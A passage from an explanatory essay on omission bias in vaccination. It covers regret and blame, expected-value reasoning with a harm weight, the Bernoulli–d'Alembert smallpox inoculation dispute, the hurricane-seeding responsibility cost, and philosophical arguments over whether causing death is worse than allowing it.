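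This would explain why some people still judged John's recommendation worse after agreeing that his intention was the same in both endings. It would also explain why they were a minority, if some people stop using the rule once they see that intention makes no difference. But a rule can have more than one purpose. Some of Spranca's subjects said people have a right to mind their own business, which does not depend on intention. Whether they were applying a rule too widely depends on whether doing harm is worse in itself, which philosophers dispute.

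A different rule may explain why people became more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard that only an unidentifiable group of children could die from the vaccine. Ritov and colleagues found that parents' fear that their own child was in the group could not account for the effect. They also found that people's answers did not change when the group was at risk from the disease instead of the vaccine.

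They explain this by a rule that is usually sensible, which is to find out whether a child is at special risk before doing something to that child. In the experiment there was no test, so waiting could not reveal whether the child was at risk. People seem to apply the rule only to actions, which would explain why the group at risk from the disease made no difference. With a real vaccine, however, a parent may reasonably hope that doctors will soon develop a test. Waiting then has some value, but the parent has to weigh it against the risk that the child catches the disease in the meantime.

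### Expecting regret and blame

People may also avoid acting because of how they expect to feel, or what they expect others to think, if things go wrong. One of Spranca's subjects preferred not to treat a patient even though treatment was slightly safer, because "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". According to MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015), people who showed omission bias in a study of a hypothetical flu vaccine similarly explained that they would feel more responsible if their child died because they had chosen the vaccine than because they had refused it.

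People regret a decision more easily when they find out what would have happened otherwise. Regret theory therefore predicts that people will choose differently when they expect to find out, as *Avoiding regret in decisions with feedback* (1995) explains. Ritov and Baron (1995) tested this with several hypothetical decisions in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*. People accepted less risk from a vaccine when the person deciding would later learn the outcome of vaccinating or not vaccinating. That knowledge did not change the medical risks, so it must have affected their answers in some other way, plausibly through regret.

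Another of Ritov and Baron's cases, about a manager who could change a production process, links regret to norm theory. People rated changing the process above leaving it alone when the manager did not know the result, or knew only that it was an improvement. When the manager learned that the other option would have been better still, people rated changing the process below leaving it alone. The same decision can therefore seem good or bad depending on what the decision-maker learns afterwards.

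The 2021 study of parents, *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, looked at moral blame. As Villanova University describes it, the researchers showed parents a vaccination policy from a doctor's office and measured their reactions. Parents with a stronger omission bias expected to be more to blame if their child suffered side effects, and less to blame if an unvaccinated child caught the disease. Together, these expectations statistically accounted for their greater distrust of medical providers and the lower priority they gave to vaccination. But the study compared different parents, so it can't rule out that those who already disliked vaccination came to expect more blame for it.

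DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) argue in *The omission strategy* that people choose harmful omissions strategically, because they know others will judge them less severely than if they had acted. An omission usually leaves less evidence that someone meant to do wrong. In line with this, Feldman and colleagues report that omission bias weakens when there is clear proof that the inaction was deliberate, and people may then judge the omission to be as immoral as the action.

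People sometimes expect to regret inaction more than action. In the replication of the tennis and witness stories, people expected the characters who stayed silent to feel slightly more regret. Feldman and colleagues suggest this is because those characters wanted the harm to happen, unlike a parent choosing a vaccine. Connolly and Reb had also found that fear of regret led some people to accept a vaccine and others to refuse it.

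Interviews with parents in Melbourne cast more doubt on the idea that a vaccine death would feel worse. Lyndal Bond conducted the 45 interviews in 1995 and 1996, including ten in families whose children had received no vaccines. She read out two statements, and *Making sense of perceptions of risk of diseases and vaccinations* (Bond and Nolan, 2011) reproduces them. In the first, people refuse vaccination because they would feel worse if the injection killed their child than if the disease did. In the second, people vaccinate because they would feel worse if their child died or suffered brain damage from a disease that an injection could have prevented.

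Most parents identified more with the second statement, whether or not they had vaccinated their children. One couple who had refused all vaccines said the first statement would never be a reason to refuse. A few parents agreed with the first statement. One said that a death from the disease would be devastating but "kind of c'est la vie", whereas she didn't think she could live with herself after a vaccine injury.

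Many parents in the interviews could imagine intense regret about not vaccinating. But the second statement reminded them that an injection could have saved the child, which may have made not vaccinating easier to regret. Unlike the first statement, it also mentioned brain damage. Many parents discussed which death was more likely instead of which would feel worse, and those who agreed with the first statement thought vaccines were the greater danger. Some refusals that look like omission bias may therefore come from mistaken beliefs about risk.

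### Benjamin Franklin's son

Benjamin Franklin wrote about this kind of regret after his four-year-old son Francis, who had not been inoculated, died of smallpox in 1736. Franklin supported inoculation, in which a doctor deliberately gave a healthy person smallpox, usually in a milder form. Inoculation could kill, but smallpox caught in the ordinary way was more dangerous.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), a rumour spread that inoculation had killed Francis and that Franklin was hiding it. Five weeks after the death, Franklin published a denial in his newspaper, the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, because the rumour was discouraging other parents from having their children inoculated. He wrote that Francis had caught smallpox "in the common Way of Infection".

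*Making the Right Decision*, a modern analysis of Franklin's choice, quotes a passage from his autobiography in which he still bitterly regretted not having had his son inoculated. Some parents refused inoculation because they thought they could never forgive themselves if it killed their child. Franklin replied that his own case showed "the regret may be the same either way", so parents should choose the safer option.

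The argument works for the hypothetical vaccine if parents would regret either kind of death equally. Among 10,000 families, ten would regret a death if nobody vaccinated and five if everybody did, so regret gives parents no reason to reject vaccination, the safer choice. Bereaved parents in both groups would also have about equally good reason to think the other choice would have saved their child, since it would have saved nearly all the children who died in either group.

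But Franklin had experienced only one of the two regrets, so he could not know that they were equal. Some parents may suffer more after a vaccine death than after a death from the disease. In this example, a parent would have to expect more than twice as much regret from a vaccine death for refusing to minimise expected regret. Refusing would then spare the parent some expected regret, but it would still double the child's risk of death.

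## What does expected value say about rare deaths caused by an intervention?

Franklin's advice to choose the safer option is a simple form of expected-value reasoning, which compares options by the average of their possible results, weighted by probability. This gives a clear answer about rare deaths once officials know the risks and have decided how much each should matter. But officials often know the risks only roughly, and people disagree about how much each should matter.

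### The decision formula

Let d be the expected deaths that a vaccination programme prevents and v the expected deaths that it causes. If every death counts equally, the ministry should vaccinate when

d > v

In the hypothetical country, d is 10 and v is 5 for every 10,000 children, so vaccinating saves five lives on balance. Someone who thinks that a caused death counts for more can multiply v by a harm weight, k, and vaccinate only when

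d > k × v

The two sides are equal when k = d/v, which is 2 here. The ministry should therefore vaccinate if its harm weight, k, is below 2 and refuse if it is above 2.

The choice of k is a moral question, but we can calculate how many more children could die under a given k. A ministry that sets k at 2 will refuse any vaccine that kills more than half as many children as it saves. If the disease kills ten in 10,000 children, refusing such a vaccine could mean almost five more deaths per 10,000 than using it. With k at 10, the difference could be almost nine. In general, if the disease kills d children, the number of additional deaths can approach d × (1 − 1/k).

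A harm weight can also change the choice between two vaccines that both save lives. Suppose one vaccine prevents all ten disease deaths and causes three, while another prevents six and causes one. Three children die with the first vaccine and five with the second, so a ministry that counts deaths equally would choose the first. With a harm weight k of 3, the first vaccine scores 10 − 9 = 1 and the second scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the ministry would choose the second and accept two more deaths.

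No finite harm weight is consistent with refusing every vaccine risk, however small. If the disease killed 10 in 10,000 children, even a parent with a harm weight of 1,000 would accept a vaccine that killed fewer than one in a million.

### Small risks in large programmes

Suppose a vaccine kills 1 in 100,000 recipients, and the disease would otherwise kill 1 in 10,000. A district that gives 10,000 doses has about a 10% chance of causing at least one death. A country that gives 10 million doses should expect about 100 deaths and is practically certain to cause some. Yet each person's risk is the same in both programmes, and so is the ratio of deaths prevented to deaths caused. On average, the district programme would prevent one death and cause 0.1, while the national programme would prevent 1,000 and cause 100.

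An official might approve the small programme but reject the large one because the large one is certain to kill somebody. That official could then split the large programme into 1,000 district programmes and approve each one separately. The same people would receive the same doses, and about 100 of them would still die.

Scale does matter when the risk is uncertain. Suppose officials think it equally likely that the vaccine is harmless or that it kills 2 in 100,000. The average risk is still 1 in 100,000, but 10 million doses would cause either no deaths or about 200. This uncertainty is a reason to begin with fewer doses and look at the results, but not to reject the vaccine, since expected deaths are still 100.

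### What a trial without deaths can show

Even if nobody in a trial dies from a vaccine, the risk of death may still be above zero. Statisticians calculate how high the risk could be before zero deaths would be surprising. If each person's risk of death is p, the chance that all n people survive is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the risk is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

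With no deaths among 30,000 vaccinated people, the bound is 1 in 10,000, so the trial cannot exclude a risk of about that size. If the vaccine killed 1 in 100,000 people, there would still be a 74% chance of no vaccine deaths among the 30,000. Many trials give some participants a placebo, and if half of the 30,000 receive one, the bound rises to 1 in 5,000. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, researchers would need 300,000 vaccinated people and no vaccine deaths.

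The less often a disease kills, the larger the trial needs to be. Suppose the disease kills a proportion D of unvaccinated people and the vaccine prevents it completely. If the trial has no vaccine deaths, vaccination is worthwhile even at the upper bound when n is greater than 3k/D. For the ministry's disease, which kills 1 in 1,000 children, the trial needs more than 3,000 vaccinated children with k at 1, and more than 6,000 with k at 2. For a disease that kills 1 in 100,000, it needs more than 300,000 even with k at 1.

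The upper bound is a pessimistic estimate of the risk. Expected-value reasoning instead uses the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each one is, and evidence from similar vaccines can help set those weights. A ministry that treated every upper bound as the true risk would reject many good vaccines against rare diseases because nobody could run a large enough trial. The rule of three can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that doctors recognise every vaccine death and that none occurs after the trial ends.

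### When to wait for more data

Officials who are unsure about a vaccine can wait for more data, but the disease keeps killing people in the meantime. Waiting saves lives only if the new data might change the decision and the deaths avoided by changing it outnumber the deaths during the delay.

Suppose the ministry's disease would kill 1,000 of a million children. Officials think there is a 90% chance that a new vaccine kills 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it kills 20 in 10,000. If they vaccinate everyone now, there is a 90% chance of 100 deaths and a 10% chance of 2,000, so they should expect 290 deaths on average, far fewer than the 1,000 from the disease.

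Waiting to find out which risk is the true one would let them reject the vaccine if it is dangerous. Let w be the number of children who die of the disease during the wait. There is a 90% chance that total deaths will be w + 100 and a 10% chance that they will be 1,000, so the expected total is 190 + 0.9w. Waiting therefore leads to fewer expected deaths than vaccinating now if w is below about 111.

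How long the officials can wait depends on how fast the disease spreads. If it kills 100 of the children a year for ten years, they can wait about 13 months. If an epidemic will kill all 1,000 within five months, they can wait only about 17 days. A harm weight of 2 would triple the number of disease deaths worth accepting during the wait, to about 333.

Waiting produces data only if somebody receives the vaccine. In this example, officials could start with 3,000 children. The dangerous vaccine would probably kill about six of them, with only a 1 in 400 chance of killing none, while the safer one would most likely kill none. Starting small would reveal a dangerous vaccine after about six deaths instead of 2,000. To detect a risk of 1 in 100,000, however, the first stage would have to include hundreds of thousands of people.

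The best choice can also differ by age. Suppose a vaccine kills 1 in 100,000 people at every age. Over the next six months, the disease will kill 1 in 1,000 older people but only 1 in 200,000 young adults. Among 100,000 older people, waiting six months would prevent one vaccine death but lead to 100 deaths from the disease. Young adults are safer waiting, because the vaccine is twice as dangerous to them as the disease. But if infections rise tenfold, the disease becomes five times as dangerous to them as the vaccine.

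Vaccinating young adults may also protect other people. If infections stay low, but every 100,000 vaccinations also prevent two deaths among people the young adults would have infected, the programme prevents 2.5 deaths for each one it causes. Vaccinating then reduces expected deaths overall, even though the young adults take on more risk than they avoid.

### Bernoulli and d'Alembert on smallpox

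A famous early dispute about such a calculation concerned smallpox inoculation, which Franklin supported. In 1760, Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician trained in medicine, sent a paper on inoculation to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) contains an English version and a modern commentary. According to the commentary, Bernoulli's paper was the first known mathematical analysis used to try to influence public health policy.

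Bernoulli did not know how the risk of smallpox varied with age, so he assumed that each year the disease infected one in eight of the people who had not yet had it, and killed one in eight of those it infected. He applied these rates to 1,300 newborns, using the astronomer Edmond Halley's table of deaths at each age. He calculated that 565 of them would reach age 25 with smallpox and 644 without it. Eliminating the disease would raise life expectancy at birth from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months.

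Bernoulli then supposed that inoculation killed 1 in 200 newborns, which he considered the worst case. That risk reduced life expectancy by less than two months, leaving a gain of about three years. By his calculation, inoculation would do more good than harm as long as it killed fewer than 100 in 943 newborns, or nearly 11%.

Bernoulli's figures imply a high break-even harm weight. Of 1,300 newborns, smallpox would kill about 100 and inoculation 6.5, a ratio of about 15. In years of life, the ratio rises to about 21, because infancy was so dangerous that a child who had lived long enough to catch smallpox could often expect more remaining years than a newborn. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) puts the remaining life expectancy of people who survived smallpox at almost 39 years from infection.

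The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bernoulli argued that the state would benefit even if inoculation killed 100 of every 943 newborns. Of 1,300 newborns, 909 would then reach their first birthday, compared with 1,000 without inoculation, but 576 would reach 25, compared with 565. He wrote that the loss would fall only on "children useless to the State", but parents had no reason to value their children in that way.

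The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked the paper at the Academy in November 1760. According to *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies* (Tröhler, 2020), d'Alembert thought that a few more years of life far in the future would not tempt anyone to risk dying at once, and that a benefit to the state would not persuade the individual who had to take the risk.

In *On the Duration of Life* (1768), D'Alembert set out the objection in symbols. A person who can expect to live *a* years gains *c* years from inoculation but has a 1 in *n* chance of losing all *a* years. Judged by expected years of life alone, inoculation is worthwhile if *c* is greater than *a*/*n*. But the person runs the whole risk within about a month, while the extra years come at the end of life, when old age may have spoiled them. D'Alembert thought both facts should count against inoculation, but he admitted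 any rule for how much would be guesswork.

He also imagined a lottery in which half of the players die at once and the other half live for 100 years. Players would live for 50 years on average, longer than they could otherwise expect, yet he thought nobody would want to enter. He raised similar doubts about money in *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities*, where he denied that a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning a million écus (French coins) was as good as an even chance of winning 1,000, although both are worth 500 on average.

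The lottery shows that people can reasonably care about more than their average length of life, but it is a poor comparison for inoculation. The average gain of about three years came from about 40 extra years for each person whom smallpox would have killed, usually in childhood, and none for everyone else, rather than from three more years of old age for everyone. The benefit looks much larger by another measure that d'Alembert discussed, the age by which half of a generation has died. In Bernoulli's figures, eliminating smallpox raises that age from 11 years and 5 months to 24 years and 3 months.

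On Bernoulli's assumptions, a person who had not had smallpox faced a 1 in 64 chance of dying from it each year. The 1 in 200 risk of dying from inoculation was therefore about the same as the risk of dying from smallpox over four months without it. Inoculation would compare less favourably for adults, since Dietz and Heesterbeek's analysis of smallpox deaths in The Hague suggests that the risk of infection was highest at around the age of seven.

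D'Alembert's extra weight for immediate deaths also differs from a harm weight. It would apply equally to a death from smallpox next week, whereas a harm weight applies only to deaths from inoculation, however long they take. Parents who cared only about how soon a death might come should refuse inoculation when smallpox is rare and accept it when an epidemic is about to arrive.

Bernoulli was furious about the criticism. In a 1768 letter to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, he complained of d'Alembert's "enormous platitudes" and said he had stopped reading d'Alembert's work. According to Dietz and Heesterbeek, he therefore missed a useful method d'Alembert had devised for calculating how long people would live without a particular cause of death. Unlike Bernoulli's method, it also works for non-infectious diseases.

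Bernoulli, in *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation* (1760), an address for a general audience, pointed out that about 1 in 333 four-year-olds died in an ordinary month, while a London hospital had lost only 1 in 593 of the people it inoculated. He concluded that nobody had yet shown that inoculation carried any risk. But the hospital's patients may have been healthier than other people, so the comparison could not show that inoculation was harmless either.

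Doctors in England had stopped inoculating newborns. Bernoulli suspected they were afraid the public would blame inoculation for the many deaths that happened at that age anyway. By his estimate, smallpox had killed half of its eventual victims by the age of four and a half. If doctors waited until the age of five, about 55 of his 1,300 children would die of smallpox first. At a risk of 1 in 200, inoculating the 416 who had not yet had the disease would kill about two more. Inoculating all 1,300 at birth, at the same risk, would kill six or seven. By a simple count of deaths, waiting would save lives only if inoculation were almost nine times as dangerous for newborns as for five-year-olds.

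Bernoulli's main calculation assumed that everyone would be inoculated, so it did not show how inoculating some people affects the rest. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that smallpox could not have persisted once about 80% of people were immune from birth, which would have protected the other 20%. Their model leaves out the danger that inoculated people could infect others. Bernoulli considered this danger, but thought that natural smallpox spread far more infection.

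### The responsibility cost of seeding a hurricane

Bernoulli thought fear of blame was leading doctors to make worse decisions. Two centuries later, the American decision analysts Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North counted a similar concern as a cost in a calculation. In *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes* (1972), they asked whether the US government should try to weaken a hurricane approaching the coast by seeding its clouds with silver iodide. They counted property damage instead of deaths, but the government likewise had to choose between leaving a natural danger alone and reducing the expected harm but having to answer for what followed.

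The analysts gave a 49% probability that seeding weakened hurricanes on average, 49% that it had no effect and 2% that it made them stronger. A seeded storm could still grow worse because hurricanes also change naturally. To allow for the legal and social consequences, the analysts added a responsibility cost equal to 50% of the damage if a seeded storm's winds rose by about a third, 30% if they rose by about a sixth and 5% if they did not change. They added nothing for seeded storms that weakened or for storms the government left alone.

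| Expected cost of a typical hurricane | Do not seed | Seed | Saving from seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the responsibility cost | $116 million | $94 million | $22 million |
| With the responsibility cost | $116 million | $111 million | $5 million |

Seeding was still the better option, but the responsibility cost had removed about three-quarters of its advantage.

The analysts applied the responsibility cost to every seeded storm that failed to weaken, whatever the reason, whereas a harm weight applies only to harm that the intervention causes. On their figures, seeding reduced the chance that a storm would grow substantially stronger from 26% to 18%, so most of the seeded storms that grew stronger would probably have done so without seeding. The responsibility cost therefore measures what people might hold the government responsible for, which can be much more than the damage the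 government causes.

Some of that cost could still be a real loss to society. Lawsuits take up the time of lawyers and courts, people may suffer more if they believe their government sent a storm towards them, and residents who lose trust in officials may ignore the next evacuation order. Klima (2012) found that Florida residents reported less anger about hurricane modification when the storm's path did not change and the damage was no worse than officials had projected. Honest forecasts might reduce this part of the cost.

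Compensation is different because government payments to storm victims are mostly a transfer, not a further loss to the country. The statistician Frederick Mosteller saw the work as an attempt to estimate what the government might have to pay. In *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, he thought it was still far from a full cost-benefit analysis, which would also have to consider whether gains in one region came with losses in another.

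Damage to an official's career harms the official, but it gives the public little reason to accept a more destructive storm. If the responsibility cost consisted only of such damage and was large enough to prevent seeding, coastal residents would bear $22 million in extra expected losses to protect the officials who made the decision. One way to separate career damage from harm to the public is to suppose that nobody could sue or dismiss the officials. The danger to their careers would then largely disappear, but the residents' distress and loss of trust would remain.

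Officials may also face blame for doing nothing. Howard and his colleagues recognised that a government that did not seed would be responsible for exposing people to a greater chance of severe damage, but they added no cost for this. At about the same time, a writer in Resources, an American environmental policy magazine, predicted that Congress and the public would put immense pressure on officials to act when a major storm approached. Counting blame only for action therefore makes seeding look worse than it would if the analysis counted blame for both choices. The Resources writer also saw possible drawbacks to seeding unrelated to blame, because some regions depended on hurricanes for rain and people might build in more dangerous places if they expected the government to weaken storms.

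Later evidence weakened the case for seeding. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, winds fell by 10% to 30% on four of the eight days when researchers seeded hurricanes. But in the mid-1980s, after observing similar changes in unseeded hurricanes, scientists concluded that they could not distinguish these drops from natural ones. Hurricanes also contained too little supercooled water, the liquid that seeding is meant to freeze, for seeding to have much chance of working. The analysts had given almost even odds that seeding had no effect, so this result does not show that they reasoned badly in 1972. But if the government had followed their calculation, it might have been held responsible for storms that seeding had not changed.

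## Is causing death morally worse than allowing it?

A harm weight above 1 makes sense only if causing a death really is harder to justify than failing to prevent one, whatever the public thinks. The responsibility cost of seeding a hurricane does not depend on this. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm, other things being equal. The harm weight, k, is 1 if the doctrine is false and above 1 if it is true, in which case whether the ministry should vaccinate depends on how far above 1 it is.

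Fiona Woollard, a philosopher who defends the doctrine, illustrates it in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*. You may let Bob drown in a river if saving him would kill you, but you may not push him in to save your own life. Both choices are between your life and his, so the difference must lie in how he would die. Woollard thinks giving up the doctrine would drastically change ordinary morality. Either people would be allowed to kill others to protect their own plans, or they would have to sacrifice far more than most now do to help those in need.

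### Two drownings in the bath

The best-known argument against the doctrine began as a criticism of doctors' rules about dying patients. In 1973, the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but let patients and families decide to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) objected that this policy could be cruel, since a patient whose treatment is stopped may suffer longer than one given a lethal injection. He then asked whether killing is worse in itself than letting someone die.

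In Rachels's example, Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but as he enters the bathroom the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. The two men have the same motive and aim, and differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die. If killing were worse in itself, Jones would have behaved less badly than Smith. Rachels thinks he did not, and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. He thinks killing seems worse because most of the killings we hear about are murders, while most of the cases we hear about of letting someone die involve doctors acting out of kindness.

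Some philosophers deny that Smith and Jones are morally equal. Frances Kamm thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Others doubt that anyone could detect a small difference between two such wicked acts. Richard Trammell compared the acts to two wines that taste the same once both are mixed with green persimmon juice. In *Morality and Consequences*, even Bennett (1980), who rejects the doctrine, did not trust people to notice every moral difference "when the seas of wickedness are running so high".

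Shelly Kagan, another critic of the doctrine, found a more basic fault in the argument. Even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, concluding that killing is never worse in itself requires assuming that a factor that matters in one case must make the same difference in every case, as if it added a fixed amount to a total. Kagan saw no reason to assume that moral factors work this way. If they multiplied instead, a difference that mattered a great deal in most cases could disappear in a few.

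The method used to argue from the bathtub cases that the distinction never matters can also produce the opposite answer. In Woollard's example, a mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital and sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. The other two will die if the rescuer stops to free Charlie, so the rescuer is permitted to drive on. In a second version, the boulder blocks the road, and the only way to reach the hospital in time is to push it onto Charlie. Most people think this would be wrong, although the motive is the same and the same people live and die.

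Bennett had already argued against the kind of view Kagan holds. He thought that a basic reason for a moral judgment, one that does not depend on particular circumstances, must count in every case. He had heard people suggest that moral factors might combine like chemicals, but never clearly enough to discuss. If Bennett is right, one well-chosen pair of cases could settle the question, but people would still have to agree on which pair to trust. Woollard accepts that the boulder cases show only that people treat the distinction as important, so defenders of the doctrine still have to explain why it is important.

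### Counting the ways to behave

Bennett's argument in *Negation and Abstention* starts from what the distinction between causing and allowing consists of. He compares two stories in which a vehicle goes over a cliff and is destroyed. In the first, a man pushes it. In the second, it is already rolling, and he does not put a rock in its way. Almost any other movement by the man in the first story would have left the vehicle safe, whereas almost any movement he could have made in the second would have ended in the same crash.

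Bennett cannot count the ways to move, because there are infinitely many, so he treats equally specific descriptions of a movement as taking up equal shares of the possibilities. For each way of kicking the rock into the vehicle's path, there are many equally specific kicks that miss, and countless movements that don't involve the rock.

Bennett argues that the distinction between bringing something about and allowing it has no moral importance. He claims that the only clear difference between them is whether few or most of the available ways of behaving would have led to the outcome, and that this proportion doesn't matter morally. If someone could have prevented a disaster, it is no excuse that most of the other things they could have done would also have led to it.

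In Bennett's view, causing death is not worse in itself than allowing it, but people believe it is because preventing harm is usually more burdensome than not causing it. An order to do something leaves fewer ways to comply than an order not to do something, and all of them may be expensive or unpleasant. He compares being banished to Liechtenstein with being banished from it, which leaves the rest of the world to live in. If the burden is what matters, a ministry with no money, staff or refrigerators has a good excuse for not vaccinating, but a ministry with the doses ready in its clinics does not.

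Critics have attacked both premises. Against the first, Frances Howard-Snyder describes an assassin, Sassan, who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would have led to the victim's death, so on Bennett's account he seems merely to allow it, although he fired the bullet. Quinn describes a man, Henry, in a room full of dust. If Henry keeps completely still, the dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills someone. By Bennett's test, Henry brings about the death by keeping still, but most people would say he allows it. Bennett replies that if Henry had to sweat and strain to keep still, it would feel more like doing something.

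Woollard doubts the second premise. A duty to move in one particular way restricts people's freedom more than a duty to avoid one particular movement, so the proportion of alternatives may matter. These objections do not affect Bennett's explanation in terms of burden, which probably accounts for much of the difference people see. But it does not explain the boulder cases, because the rescuer would save the same two men in both.

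### Does it matter to the person who dies?

Consequentialists, who judge choices only by their results, think the doctrine is false. They include the philosopher Peter Singer and Jonathan Baron, the psychologist behind the vaccine experiments. They argue that a child who dies from a vaccine loses as much as one who dies from the disease, so the two deaths should count equally. This conclusion follows if only consequences count, but defenders of the doctrine reject that premise, so the argument will not persuade them without further support.

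*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, offers such support without assuming consequentialism. Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital soon. She sees a man, Wilfred, far ahead on the road, but cannot tell whether he is injured and needs her help or is stuck on a narrow bridge and blocking her way. The doctrine allows her to drive past and live if he is injured, but requires her to stop and die rather than run him over if he is on the bridge.

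Wilfred would lose the same life in either case, and he has no reason to prefer one death to the other. According to the essay, the distinction between causing and allowing death would matter in itself only if it reflected something the potential victim has reason to care about. Since Wilfred has no such reason, it is hard to see why Maria should have to die in one case and not the other.

Wilfred could say that he cares about not being wronged, and that Maria would wrong him only if she ran him over. According to the essay, this is circular because it assumes that killing him is wrong in a way that letting him die is not. A better answer would have to identify something other than their lives that people have reason to want and that the doctrine protects. Quinn and Woollard try to provide such an answer.

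The essay's objection does not apply to practical reasons for the doctrine. A rule against causing harm may help people trust one another or make clear who must deal with which problem. Woollard's *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* defends the doctrine indirectly, by appealing to people's limited powers of thought. Nobody can consider every harmful effect of what they do, so people must respond to the effects that are easy to notice. This is a weaker reason for a ministry to give caused deaths extra weight if its statisticians have already estimated both risks. If causing deaths reduces trust in vaccination, the ministry can include the effects of that lost trust in its forecast and leave k at 1.

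### Does the wording explain the intuition?

Some critics try to discredit the intuition behind the doctrine rather than find a counterexample. They start from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People chose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When they read that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When others read that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22% preferred it.

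Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to loss aversion, since wording can change whether people see an outcome as a loss or a missed gain. Philosophers including Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have used this result to question the doctrine. People may condemn killing more than letting die because they see a killing as a loss and a failure to rescue as a missed gain. If so, the intuition depends on how the case is described and is poor evidence about morality.

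Kamm replies with a case in which everyone has a healthy life to lose. A plague of poisonous snakes will soon kill anyone who has not had anti-venom. You are driving five healthy people to hospital to get it, and you can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person who is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to kill the one. The vaccine case is similar because the five children and the ten are all healthy when the ministry decides.

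This reply is not quite enough by itself. If you stop the car, the five will die, so a critic can still describe reaching the hospital as a gain for them. The dispute is then about the baseline, the course of events we compare an act with to decide whether it causes harm or merely allows it. Kamm argues that the baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where a harm has more than one sufficient cause, and that wording does not determine it. By this standard, the baseline is that the ten children die, whether a leaflet calls them "lives lost" or "lives not saved".

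Camilla Colombo points out that Kamm's answer relies on a particular account of the distinction between doing and allowing. She still thinks people's intuitions about the distinction are generally trustworthy in ordinary cases, but less so when a case is unusual or lacks detail. A vaccine already in routine use may be a harder case, because it is unclear whether "not intervening" means withdrawing the vaccine or continuing to give it. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on intuitions about such cases, but they do not show that the doctrine is false.

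### Foot on rights against interference

Foot based the doctrine on people's right not to be interfered with and the right they sometimes have to be helped. She argues that interfering with someone takes more justification than withholding help. In her view, someone who does harm interferes, by starting a harmful sequence of events or keeping one going when it would otherwise have stopped, while someone who allows harm only withholds help. She concludes that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

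According to Foot, few people think that murdering someone for the price of a winter coat is no worse than buying the coat instead of giving the money to Oxfam. Woollard objects that this shows only that people believe in the two kinds of rights. Someone who doubts that killing is worse than letting die will also doubt that rights against interference are stronger, so Foot still has to explain why they are stronger.

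Foot's account of harmful sequences also needs some revision. Quinn describes a man who usually refuels an elderly neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes. The man allows the death, although the neighbour did not seem to be in danger before he left. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard suggests asking whether the sequence is suitably independent of the agent, rather than whether it has already begun. On this view, a ministry that turns down a vaccine before an epidemic arrives can still be allowing the later deaths. But Woollard admits that Foot does not explain what makes a sequence independent in the right way.

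### A say over one's own body

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to explain why rights against interference are stronger than rights to aid. Suppose killing and letting die were equally hard to justify. Others could then destroy your body whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose. If they had to leave you alone, it would be because your loss was greater than their gain, not because you had any authority over your body. Quinn concludes that your body would then belong to the community. He argues that since people's bodies do belong to them, killing must be harder to justify than letting die.

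This partly answers the essay about Wilfred. Wilfred may not care how he dies, but he has reason to care whether other people may use or destroy his body whenever the total benefit is large enough. The argument also makes consent important, because someone who agrees to a risk has had a say. If parents understand that a vaccine could kill their child and still accept it, a death from the vaccine does not show that the ministry treated the child as common property.

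Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's reasoning would support almost any set of special protections. A society could give rights over the upper half of the body priority over those over the lower half, and people would still have some say over their bodies. Quinn had shown that people need some protection, but not why it should depend on the distinction between doing and allowing.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill this gap with the idea of imposition. In her main example, a snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he reaches a hospital. If Bob pushes a boulder out of his way and it crushes Victor, his behaviour intrudes on Victor's body. If the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob has to stop it with his car and die, then Victor's needs intrude on what belongs to Bob. Her argument has four steps:

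1. Something belongs to a person only if others may not damage it, or demand the use of it, whenever that would do more good.
2. Someone who does harm affects what belongs to the victim, and a duty to prevent harm puts what belongs to the agent at the victim's use.
3. People's bodies therefore belong to them only if doing harm is hard to justify and allowing harm is often permissible.
4. People's bodies do belong to them, so some version of the doctrine is true.

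Woollard can answer Howard-Snyder, because protecting only the upper half of the body would not stop either kind of intrusion on the rest of it. But a consequentialist can reject the first step of her argument. People could have a weaker authority over their bodies, where others are usually forbidden to harm them because such a rule has good results. Woollard thinks this is too weak for their bodies to genuinely belong to them, but anyone who accepts only this weaker authority has little reason to accept her conclusion.

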